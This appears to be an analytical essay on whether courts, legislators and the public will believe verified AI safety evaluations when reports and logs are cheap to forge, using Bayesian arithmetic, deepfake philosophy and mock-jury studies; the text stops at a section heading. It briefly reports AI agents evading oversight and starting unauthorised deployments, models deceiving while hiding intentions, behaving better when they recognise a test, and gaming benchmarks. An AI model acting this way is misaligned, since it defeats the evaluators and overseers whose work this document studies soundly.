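# Whether Audiences Will Believe Verified AI Safety Claims When Fabrication Is Cheap

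## What it takes for a verified safety claim to be believed

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer or a government that it knows a system's risks and that they are acceptably low, or that a safeguard works. Few outsiders can check such a claim, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems (called frontier AI) and much of the information that bears on safety is confidential, including how the company trained the model, what its own staff use it for, and how often its monitoring misses something. Companies and governments therefore turn to outside experts, who test the systems and publish their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test their models, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to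 hire an independent auditor every year.

Expert verification of a safety claim is useful only if people believe it. It reaches judges, legislators and newspaper readers as a document, a quotation or a clip, and anyone with a laptop can now cheaply fabricate any of these. Will these audiences still believe sound verification?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it lies about its own mistakes. An audit is broader, in that an outside party checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, usually with evaluations as part of the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats the audit as the formal process and evaluations as procedures within it. The evaluator is whoever runs an evaluation or an audit. Verification is an expert's check that the evidence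 supports a particular claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of confirming a company's figure for the computing power it used for training. Verification in this sense is complete once the expert has finished, whether or not anyone else is persuaded.

Citizens can ignore a verified safety claim, but institutional audiences, such as courts, regulators, legislatures and insurers, must act on evidence. A judge who doubts a report still has to rule, and an insurer still has to set a price.

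### The path of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its staff use AI agents in their daily research, and that its monitoring is good enough that no group of agents could run for long without human knowledge or permission. The company has access to the agents, the logs and the people who built the monitoring, while an outsider has only the claim. Public information is seldom enough for an outsider to check it because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, such information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld the bad results.

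Developers therefore bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts. The company expects this to "help validate safety claims". In most cases the outsider tests a version of the model remotely through an interface and never sees how the company uses it. That access would not be enough to verify a claim about internal monitoring.

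METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this kind of claim at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear before METR wrote the public version. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures, so the developer's claim would have been half supported.

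METR also listed what readers could not see. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could redact confidential details, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced such decisions. However, the companies had no right to veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

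Few reports offer this much context. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for describing their access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how they were chosen and paid. Only 3 of the 20 described the evaluators' background. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and the sample includes documents that developers wrote about their own models. Still, the reports gave readers little information for deciding whether to trust the evaluators.

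Different readers may also receive different reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and the body overseeing its verifier should get the full findings. A business customer or an insurer would get the part relevant to its use, without the developer's trade secrets. A further tier would pool anonymous insights from many evaluations.

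The final audience for a verified safety claim is someone like a United States senator. On 30 September 2026, the head of the evaluator Apollo Research testified to a Senate subcommittee about models that deceive people while hiding their intentions, as Hobbhahn recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). The senators could question him but could not rerun his tests. They also could not question OpenAI's chief executive, who had declined an invitation, according to the subcommittee's chairman, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). State legislators are in much the same position. Many want mandatory audits while still learning what evaluators do, as News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

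Such a reader has to accept at least four things: that the company gave the evaluator the real model and true information, that the tests measured what matters, that the evaluator chose fairly what to leave out, and that the document they are reading is the one the evaluator wrote. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If any of the four is false, the safety claim could still be true, but the reader has only about as much reason to believe it as the developer's unsupported statement gave them.

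### What a forger can make

Each step on this path leaves behind text, pictures or sound, and AI systems can now produce all three. An internal memo or an engineer's email pleading for a delay is a few hundred words in a house style that a language model can copy from public examples. Logs and test transcripts are also plain text, so a forger can generate thousands of log lines with plausible timestamps, or an invented conversation in which a named model plots against its owners. Voice cloning and video generation can produce a fake recording of an executive admitting that the tests went badly.

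A forger can fake experts as easily as evidence. They can invent an evaluating organisation with a website, staff portraits and past publications, or appear on a video call with the face and voice of a real scientist. A fake report with charts, footnotes and a logo takes little longer to produce than a memo, and changing one number in a genuine report takes even less time. The same tools can make a dangerous system look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

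Some easily made forgeries are also easy to detect. A reader can expose a fake report from a known evaluator by looking for it on the evaluator's website or by calling the evaluator. Forgery is harder when a document has to agree with records that other people hold. That is why it helps to have provenance, a record of where a document, recording or result came from and who has handled it. But checking takes effort, and many people will see only a screenshot.

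Provenance can establish that the evaluator wrote the report, but not whether the company gave the evaluator false material. Of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define, only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible. A company could also hand over an incomplete record in good faith if its AI agents had evaded its oversight, as agents did in recent incidents cited by Charnock, Williams and colleagues. Even a genuine result may mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, a problem that Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness.

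### Four failures that look alike

When a safety report changes nobody's mind and nobody's conduct, the cause may be any of four things.

Someone may have forged the evidence. An audience that rejects it is then right to do so, and the cure is better provenance.

Even when a valid signature proves where a result came from, the test behind it may have been poor. Evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access like an employee's, though OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than its promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). More access would not settle what to measure.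 Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's benchmarks may show only that training taught the model to game them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has likewise judged the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

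Audiences may reject a safety claim even when the test was good and the report is authentic. This is a separate problem, and the main subject here. Their reasons may have little to do with the test. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. When documents are easy to fake, people who know this may also discount all of them, and anyone embarrassed by a genuine report can call it a fake.

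Such disbelief can be reasonable. Evaluators who need a company's goodwill have a motive to go easy on it, and closer access may make the problem worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan to seat auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A citizen has defensible grounds for discounting every report from such an evaluator, but doing so means rejecting the sound reports too. Readers who accept a report as true may still draw conclusions its findings don't support, because alarming results from staged tests are easy to misread, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns.

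Finally, an audience may believe the evidence and do nothing. The best count so far comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), which collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. It also tracked policy responses to a larger set of 211 findings. Forty were taken up in policy in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

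These numbers do not measure disbelief, because the public record would look the same whether a company had fixed a fault quietly, believed the finding but judged the repair too costly, or thought the evaluators were wrong. A legislature's inaction on a report is just as hard to interpret. Anyone studying belief has to measure it separately from action.

### Discernment and general scepticism

Nor is more belief always better, since some reports deserve none. What one wants from an audience is discernment: believing sound evidence more than unsound evidence. (Researchers who study juries call this sensitivity.) A simple measure is a subtraction:

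discernment = share of sound reports believed − share of unsound reports believed

General scepticism means believing all evidence less, sound and unsound alike. The two are easy to confuse, because both reduce belief in bad reports.

Suppose an audience believes 80% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones, then hears a warning that forged safety reports are circulating. It might respond in two ways.

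| | Sound reports believed | Unsound reports believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| After: better discernment | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| After: general scepticism | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Only the first response widens the gap between the audience's belief in true claims and its belief in false ones. The second reduces belief in both by the same amount.

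The cost of that depends on how common unsound reports are. Suppose that 90 reports in every 100 are sound. Before the warning the audience believes 72 sound reports and 4 unsound ones. If its discernment improves, it believes 72 and 2. If it merely grows sceptical it believes 54 and 2, and has given up 18 good reports to escape 2 bad ones. (The ratio of the two percentages does rise in both cases, from 2 to 4 and from 2 to 3, so a report that the sceptical audience accepts is somewhat likelier to be sound than before. It accepts far fewer of them.)

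The example also shows why studies of such warnings need to include genuine material as well as fakes. If an experimenter showed people only fakes, belief would fall from 40% to 20% under either response, and the experimenter might conclude that the warning had worked. Including genuine material would show whether people had learned to tell real from fake or had become less willing to believe anything.

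Almost nobody has tested belief in AI safety reports by showing participants sound and unsound examples, warning some of them, and measuring how much they believe each kind. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from formal theory about how much a report should change a reasonable person's beliefs, mock-jury experiments and the practice of real courts, experiments on misinformation and science communication, the record of audits in fields such as elections and finance, opinion surveys about AI, and responses to the safety reports evaluators published in 2026.

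## Theory: how far a report should move a reasonable audience

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply with odds. A 50% chance that a system is safe is odds of 1 to 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's mind. A report with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim.

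Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is 50% likely to be safe, and a genuine audit comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.1 if it is not. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which should move the reader from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. An unfavourable report has a ratio of 1/9 and should move the reader down to 10%.

### When some of the reports are fraudulent

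Now let a share f of the reports that reach this reader be fraudulent. Someone has either forged them or bought them from a compliant auditor, and they are always favourable. The remaining share, 1 − f, are genuine audits with the error rates above. So:

P(favourable, if safe) = f + 0.9(1 − f) = 0.9 + 0.1f

P(favourable, if unsafe) = f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.9f

likelihood ratio = (0.9 + 0.1f) / (0.1 + 0.9f)

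| Fraudulent share (f) | Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | Belief in safety after a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 72% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 10% |

The first few frauds do the most harm. At f = 0.1 the likelihood ratio has already fallen by almost half, because fraud adds far more favourable reports about unsafe systems than about safe ones. Genuine audits would pass 10 of 100 unsafe systems and 90 of 100 safe ones. Fraud raises the number of favourable reports to 19 and 91 respectively.

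Better testing cannot make up for this. If genuine audits never erred, the likelihood ratio would be 1/f, so at f = 0.3 the reader's belief could rise only to 77%. In this example, cutting fraud from 30% to 10% helps more, raising belief to 83% even with the ordinary test.

Unfavourable reports keep their full force. Only genuine audits produce them, so their probability is 0.1(1 − f) if the system is safe and 0.9(1 − f) if it is not, and the factor (1 − f) cancels. They become rarer as fraud spreads, but a reader who sees one should still drop to 10%. (This assumes that developers cheat equally often whether or not their systems are safe. If only the developers of unsafe systems cheat, 30% of the time, a favourable report takes the reader to 71% and an unfavourable one to 14%, since some of the bad news has gone missing.)

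That advantage disappears once a developer's rivals can forge reports too. Suppose 30% of reports are fraudulent and favourable, and another 10% are unfavourable forgeries by competitors or hostile activists. An unfavourable report now has probability 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16 if the system is safe and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 if it is not, so the reader's confidence that the system is safe should drop only to 20%. If a quarter of all reports are forged in each direction, that confidence should be 70% after a favourable report and 30% after an unfavourable one. An honest auditor who has found something alarming then loses about as much credibility as one who has found nothing wrong.

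### Fakes as mimics

Philosophers reached the same conclusion about deepfakes, which are realistic recordings, made with machine learning, of things people never said or did. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported an argument by Don Fallis of Northeastern University that people trust video partly because it has been hard to fake, and that it would carry less information once faking became easy. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) sets out his full argument.

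Fallis's analysis rests on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that an older account, Fred Dretske's, required the signal to raise some probability to one. By Dretske's standard, a video carries no information that an event happened if there is any real chance it was forged. On Skyrms's account, the video can lose some of its information without losing all of it. Fallis measures this loss with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the video is if the event happened with how probable it is if the event did not happen.

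His analogy is with coral snakes, whose bright bands warn predators of venom. Where harmless species have evolved the same bands, predators that cannot tell the species apart learn less from the bands, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Similarly, a genuine audit becomes weaker evidence when convincing imitations circulate, through no fault of the auditor.

How much evidential value a report loses depends on how likely the audience thought the claim was beforehand. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, illustrate Fallis's worry with a video of a politician committing a crime, which viewers could once consider 90% likely to be true but can now consider only 50% likely. The video is no longer evidence for a viewer who started at 50%, but it is still strong evidence for one who started at 10%, for whom the likelihood ratio has fallen from 81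 to 9.

Some philosophers set a stricter test. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers the view that a true belief is not knowledge if its holder could easily have been wrong, however improbable the error. For example, people with a lottery ticket do not know that it will lose, though it almost certainly will. On this view, even rare deepfakes could stop people from knowing things by watching videos. But an insurer can still set a price using a probability of 83%, as long as it knows the figure is no longer 90%.

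### How recordings keep people honest

Fallis's argument takes the share of fakes as given. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives a reason to expect dishonesty to grow. People mostly learn about public events from other people, and recordings help keep their accounts accurate. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, Rini argues, recordings have this effect without being played, because a witness who might have been recorded has a reason to be careful.

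Suppose a company could gain $10 million by lying about how well it monitors its AI agents, would lose $100 million if exposed, and faces a 30% chance that a leaked log or recording will contradict it. If audiences believe such leaks 90% of the time, the expected loss is $27 million, which is more than the company would gain by lying. At 30%, the expected loss falls to $9 million and lying becomes profitable. This can happen without anyone forging anything, as long as the company could plausibly call the leak a fake. Writers on deepfakes call this the liar's dividend.

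Rini expects trust to fail through a series of public disputes that she calls backstop crises. In such a crisis, a damaging recording appears, its subject says it is fabricated, experts disagree on television, and the public divides along party lines. Even if most people get that case right, they learn that someone can reasonably dispute a recording, and they trust the next one less.

Rini takes seriously the objection that photo editing has been easy for decades without any such collapse. One of her answers is that video has helped sustain trust in photographs, because people can ask for footage when a picture looks odd. Another is that corroborating evidence used to be hard to fake. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and pointed out that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because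 nobody believed that anyone could fake two matching videos overnight. With machine learning, a forger who is asked for more evidence can fabricate that too. The same applies to safety evidence, since anyone who can invent one log file can invent others that agree with it.

### Do the fakes reach the audience?

Three replies to Fallis and Rini have been influential, and each identifies something that could keep f low.

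Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the loss is serious. They point out that animals also fake signals, but signalling survives because several things keep it mostly honest. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as when a hungry chick begs from its parent. The signal may be physically hard to fake. For example, a spider's weight determines how strongly it can shake a web. Faking may be a greater burden than signalling honestly, or other animals may punish cheats. They find all of these safeguards in photography.

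Most of these safeguards are weak for safety reports. A developer that wants to release a product does not share the public's interest in learning whether it is dangerous. The argument that faking is difficult is also weaker now. In 2022 a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing skill, considerable time and a lot of footage of the target, but a fake report today takes a few minutes. Even by the paper's account, a signal can stop working when faking it becomes as easy as producing it honestly and the other safeguards are too weak. The remaining safeguard is punishment, which works only when someone can identify the forger.

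They also argue that trust should depend on the stakes. A bee that lands on a flower without pollen loses little, so it should keep visiting flowers even when most are empty. Likewise, people can go on trusting videos if most of the fakes are jokes about cats. This reasoning is sound, but it supports more caution about AI safety claims, because wrongly believing one can do serious harm. If wrongly believing a safety claim is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a reader should act on the claim only when at least 80% sure of it. In the worked example, a favourable report meets that threshold only while f is below about one in seven. If wrongly believing the claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and any fraud at all puts the report below it.

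Finally, they observe that fakes depend on people trusting videos. If people stopped believing videos, nobody would gain by faking them, so the proportion of fakes should settle at a level where genuine videos still have some value as evidence. However, that proportion could still be too high for an insurer or a regulator to act on a video. The argument also assumes that forgers want to be believed, whereas Rini describes some who flood the public with conflicting fakes so that it will stop trusting anything.

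Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects more to Rini than to Fallis. Rini holds that watching a recording has been like seeing the event oneself, and that deepfakes make it more like being told about it. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always depended on a community of photographers, editors and publishers who follow rules and punish those who break them, so watching a recording was never like seeing the event. Deepfakes are another violation of those rules, and the practice already survives many, so the loss is one of degree.

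His evidence is the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 a Paris portraitist pasted the heads of revolutionaries onto photographs of actors to illustrate atrocities. American newspapers retouched and staged pictures for decades. This changed through professional norms rather than new camera technology, as press photographers came to define themselves as people who did not fake and "faker" became an insult.

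This is good evidence that a profession can restore trust in a medium that anyone can falsify, but doing so can take decades. Newspaper fakery was widespread in the 1880s and still appeared in the 1920s. Evaluators of AI systems score low on reporting their own access and funding, which suggests that they are at an early stage of the same process. Professional norms also bind only members of the profession, so they may discourage an auditor from selling a favourable report but can't stop an outsider from forging one in the auditor's name.

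Keith Harris's reply, *Real Fakes* (2022), bears most directly on easy forgery. Harris argues that genuine evidence is weaker the more prone its environment is to contain convincing, relevant fakes, which depends on forgers' means and motives and on who is removing the fakes. The fakes need not already exist, since a viewer whom a forger could easily have fooled is in a poor position even if the forger never tried. But the mere ability to fake is not enough to weaken evidence, because people learn from one another all the time even though anyone can lie. A video of a politician uttering a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, because hardly anyone would bother to forge the platitude. By the same reasoning, a reader should assume a higher f for a report that clears a valuable model days before its release than for a routine one, even if nobody has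 yet caught a forged safety report.

Harris adds that the danger comes mostly from unfamiliar channels. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he compares video to testimony. The same footage is strong evidence from a reputable broadcaster but weak evidence from an anonymous account, however real it looks.

In the worked example, suppose an evaluator publishes 100 genuine reports on its website and forgers post 100 favourable fakes on social media. A reader who sees only screenshots, and cannot tell which are genuine, is looking at a pool that is half fake (f = 0.5), so a favourable report justifies 63% confidence in the claim. If forgery becomes easier and the number of fakes grows to 900, f rises to 0.9 and a favourable report justifies only 52% confidence. A favourable report read on the evaluator's website justifies 90% in both cases. Easier forgery therefore lowers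 the value of a report only if the audience cannot tell the channels carrying the fakes from the evaluator's own.

This is the best of the three replies, but it deals only with forged reports. Bought reports appear on the auditor's real website with a real signature, so if 10% of the reports there are bought, no authentication can raise the reader's confidence above 83%. The remedy also depends on people trusting the right channels. Harris points out that broadcasters whom most people trusted carried the Moon landing live and some viewers still decided that it was staged, while people who trust a bad source will overlook even crude manipulation. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to detect, and likewise relies more on institutions than on digital tools for protection.

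### Judging the report and its source together

So far the reader's estimate of f has been fixed. In practice, people also learn about an auditor from what the auditor reports. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a witness who is either reliable or gives answers that have nothing to do with the truth. The listener does not know which, and so has to update beliefs about the claim and the witness at the same time. Trust in the witness rises if a reliable witness would have been more likely than an unreliable one to give that answer, and falls if less likely.

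A bought auditor, who always reports favourably, is an extreme case of their unreliable witness. Suppose three readers all think there is a 30% chance that an auditor is bought, but begin with different views of the system. The auditor then publishes a favourable report.

| Belief in safety before | Belief in safety after | Belief that the auditor is bought, before | Belief that the auditor is bought, after |
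|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 22% | 30% | 70% |

A favorable report surprises the reader who thought the system was dangerous, and the easiest explanation is that somebody paid the auditor to pass it. That reader becomes slightly less worried about the system and much more suspicious of the auditor. This is reasonable, because a reader who gives the system a 10% chance of being safe should expect an honest auditor to pass it only 18% of the time and a bribed one to pass it every time.

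An unfavourable report has the opposite effect, because in this model it proves that the auditor is not bought. An auditor's first critical finding should therefore make its later approvals more persuasive. A developer could exploit this by paying for reports that contain a few harmless criticisms, and readers who suspect this should give the auditor less credit for them.

Judging sources this way relies on the reader's original opinion, which may be wrong. If a sceptical reader is wrong and the system is safe, an accurate report damages an honest auditor's reputation. *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow, 2018) uses simulated reasoners to compare rating a source by whether its reports fit prior expectations with rating it by checking outcomes, and shows the harm done by misjudging the quality of one's evidence. Weather forecasts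 can be checked against the weather every day, but an AI auditor who says that a catastrophe is unlikely may go years without any event that would show whether the estimate was good, which leaves readers with little to go on except their expectations.

### Two auditors with one funder

A developer facing doubts about its auditor might hire a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two could be compromised together. (How auditors are paid, and what that does to their findings, is a matter for the record of audits in other fields.)

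If an auditor has a 30% chance of being bought, one favourable report takes the undecided reader to 72%. If a second auditor has the same chance of being bought, independently of the first, the likelihood ratios of two favourable reports multiply to give 2.51 × 2.51 ≈ 6.3. This takes the reader to 86%, a gain of fourteen percentage points from the second report. If the same company funds both auditors, so that either both are honest or both are bought, the probability of two favourable reports is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.867 when the system is safe and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.307 when it is not. The ratio is then 2.8, and the reader reaches only 74%, a gain of two points.

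Adding still more auditors with the same funder weakens the evidence. Ten favourable reports out of ten should leave the reader 64% confident that the system is safe, which is lower than after a single favourable report. Honest auditors err one time in ten, so if their errors are independent, all ten would pass a safe system only about 35% of the time. Bought auditors always agree, so a unanimous result starts to suggest that the auditors were bought. The same calculation applies to anything else auditors share that could make all their reports wrong at once, such as a set of test questions or a version of the model that the developer prepared for them.

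### Why the same report can drive people apart

The three readers in the table above disagreed about the auditor, but all became more confident that the system was safe. Reasonable people can also move in opposite directions, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). If two people are considering a single claim and agree on how probable the evidence would be if it were true or false, they must move the same way. They can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

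Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, agree about how auditors behave. An independent auditor has the usual error rates. An auditor controlled by the company reports favourably 90% of the time when the system is unsafe and only 50% of the time when it is safe, because companies in trouble commission reassuring reports. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the company controls this auditor and a 70% chance that the system is safe. Ben puts these chances at 90% and 30%. The auditor publishes a favourable report.

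Ana gives the report a probability of 0.86 if the system is safe and 0.18 if it is not, so reading it raises her confidence that the system is safe from 70% to 92%. Ben puts these probabilities at 0.54 and 0.82, so his confidence falls from 30% to 22%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same report, but they disagree more after reading it.

Jern, Chang and Kemp reanalysed several well-known studies of polarisation in this way and found that some of the behaviour psychologists had called biased was consistent with sound reasoning. In a new experiment, people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicted. This makes public reactions to an audit hard to interpret. If supporters and critics of a company diverge after reading the same report, they may be reasoning badly, or they may disagree about who controls the auditor. Researchers could tell which only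 by asking people about the auditor as well as the system. If the disagreement is about the auditor, publishing more of its reports may widen the gap. Evidence about the auditor's independence that both Ana and Ben accept would bring them together.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

This analysis does not establish how real audiences behave. Every figure here depends on an assumed value of f, and no one has measured what share of AI safety reports are forged or bought, or what share readers believe are. Rini likewise calls her claims about the consequences of backstop crises speculative, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga say that whether fakes will become common and do serious damage is an empirical question.

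Bayes' rule provides a standard for measuring people's reactions to a report, but it doesn't describe how they actually react. They may never think about likelihood ratios, may judge the report by its logo, or may stop believing anything once they hear that forgeries exist. If an experimenter truthfully told participants that one report in fifty was fraudulent, their belief in a favourable report should fall from 90% to 88%. If it fell to 63%, they would be treating the reports as though half of them were fraudulent.

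## Mock-jury experiments on disputed expert testimony

Psychologists have measured people's reactions to expert evidence since the 1980s, mostly with mock juries. Volunteers read, hear or watch a shortened trial, then give a verdict and rate the witnesses. The experimenter randomly assigns them to versions of the trial that differ in a few details, such as the expert's fee or whether the expert's study had a control group. If one version produces more convictions than chance would explain, the differing details caused the increase. When the quality of the evidence is one of those details, researchers can test whether jurors distinguish strong evidence from weak or are sceptical of all of it.

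General scepticism is the more common result. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of studies from before 1995 in which an expert explained to jurors why eyewitnesses make mistakes. Jurors became more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of 12 studies. The reviewers could also check in eight of the studies whether jurors had become better at telling reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones, and jurors had improved in only two.

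### What an opposing expert does

In 1993 the United States Supreme Court ruled, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, that judges must check whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The justices also expected cross-examination and opposing experts to limit the damage from any junk science that got through. Many people hope that public debate about AI will work the same way, and that if an evaluator's report is bad, a rival expert will point this out and the audience will notice.

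Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested the idea in an experiment published in 2008. Their participants, community members rather than students, read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods. Guilty verdicts became more common whenever the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed it. If opposition worked as the justices expected, it should have hurt the flawed research much more than the sound research. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, concludes that opposing testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of experts without making them more sensitive to quality.

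Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had found the same pattern across three studies, whose cases included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She also tried some improvements to the safeguard and judged them promising but said they needed more testing.

Doubt about both experts can hurt one side more than the other. The defence in the 2008 experiment was relying on its expert to raise a doubt about guilt, so the prosecution gained if the two experts cancelled each other out. In a dispute about an AI system, doubt about both experts would help the developer if it may release a model unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, but would help the critics if the developer must first show that the model is safe.

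Levett and Kovera published a second study in 2009 on why this happens. Opposition seems to bring two rules of thumb to mind, according to Kovera: experts are hired guns, and experts who disagree must come from a field that has not made up its mind. Jurors who applied these rules doubted both witnesses. (The researchers measured these thoughts instead of varying them, so it is less certain that the thoughts caused the doubt.)

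Whether the jurors are being unreasonable depends on how selective the critics are. By Bayes' rule, an objection should lower confidence in a report only if experts object more often to unsound reports than to sound ones. Lawyers, at least, do not object selectively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes an experiment in which Kovera and two colleagues showed attorneys an opposing expert's study, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, regardless of its quality. An objection from someone who objects to nearly everything has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should barely change a reader's confidence. But if a critic objects to 95% of unsound reports and only 20% of sound ones, a reader who was 80% sure of a report should drop to 46% on hearing the objection. In a trial, the mere fact that experts disagree means very little, because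 each side can look for an expert who will agree with it.

### Which flaws people notice

Jurors mostly cannot avoid these rules of thumb by judging the research for themselves. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 community members read about a child sexual abuse trial in which an expert described his own study of witness memory. Depending on the version they read, the study was sound, lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the other two. Experiments by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez likewise found that jurors missed confounds and experimenter bias. Many people also fail to notice a missing control group, and Kovera reports that jurors who enjoy effortful thinking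 are better at spotting it.

All of these flaws can occur in AI evaluations. A report that a safeguard stopped 95% of attacks lacks a control group if it omits how many would have failed without the safeguard. A comparison between models is confounded if the testers gave the safer-looking model better instructions. Graders who know which answers came from the supposedly safer model may mark them generously. On this evidence, a lay reader would sometimes notice the missing control group but usually miss the other two flaws.

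Judges do no better than jurors at spotting flawed research. In an experiment described in an Association for Psychological Science article, judges read about a psychologist's planned testimony in a workplace harassment case and were as likely to admit her study when it was badly flawed as when it was sound. In a later experiment, judges were likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable. This matters for AI because the institutional audiences for safety reports include many people with an education like a judge's. Scientific training seems to help. According to the same article, advanced psychology students are much better at evaluating research methods than advanced law students.

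Some of the newest evidence is more encouraging about whether people take sample size into account. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave about 360 people short criminal cases in which a lawyer cited research on false memories to cast doubt on a witness. Half of the participants had doctorates. Laypeople rated their confidence in the research at 68 out of 100 when the study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about 10. The gap was wider among people with doctorates, at 70 and 43.

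Other marks of quality had less effect. People with doctorates had slightly more confidence in replications and in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, than in a single original study, but laypeople did not distinguish between them. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data so that they can't quietly change it afterwards, made no difference to laypeople, whose confidence averaged 60 whether or not a study was preregistered. These participants had read a glossary explaining such terms and passed a comprehension test on it. Evaluators who publish their test plans in advance should expect the label alone to add little to public confidence.

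### When criticism of a method gets through

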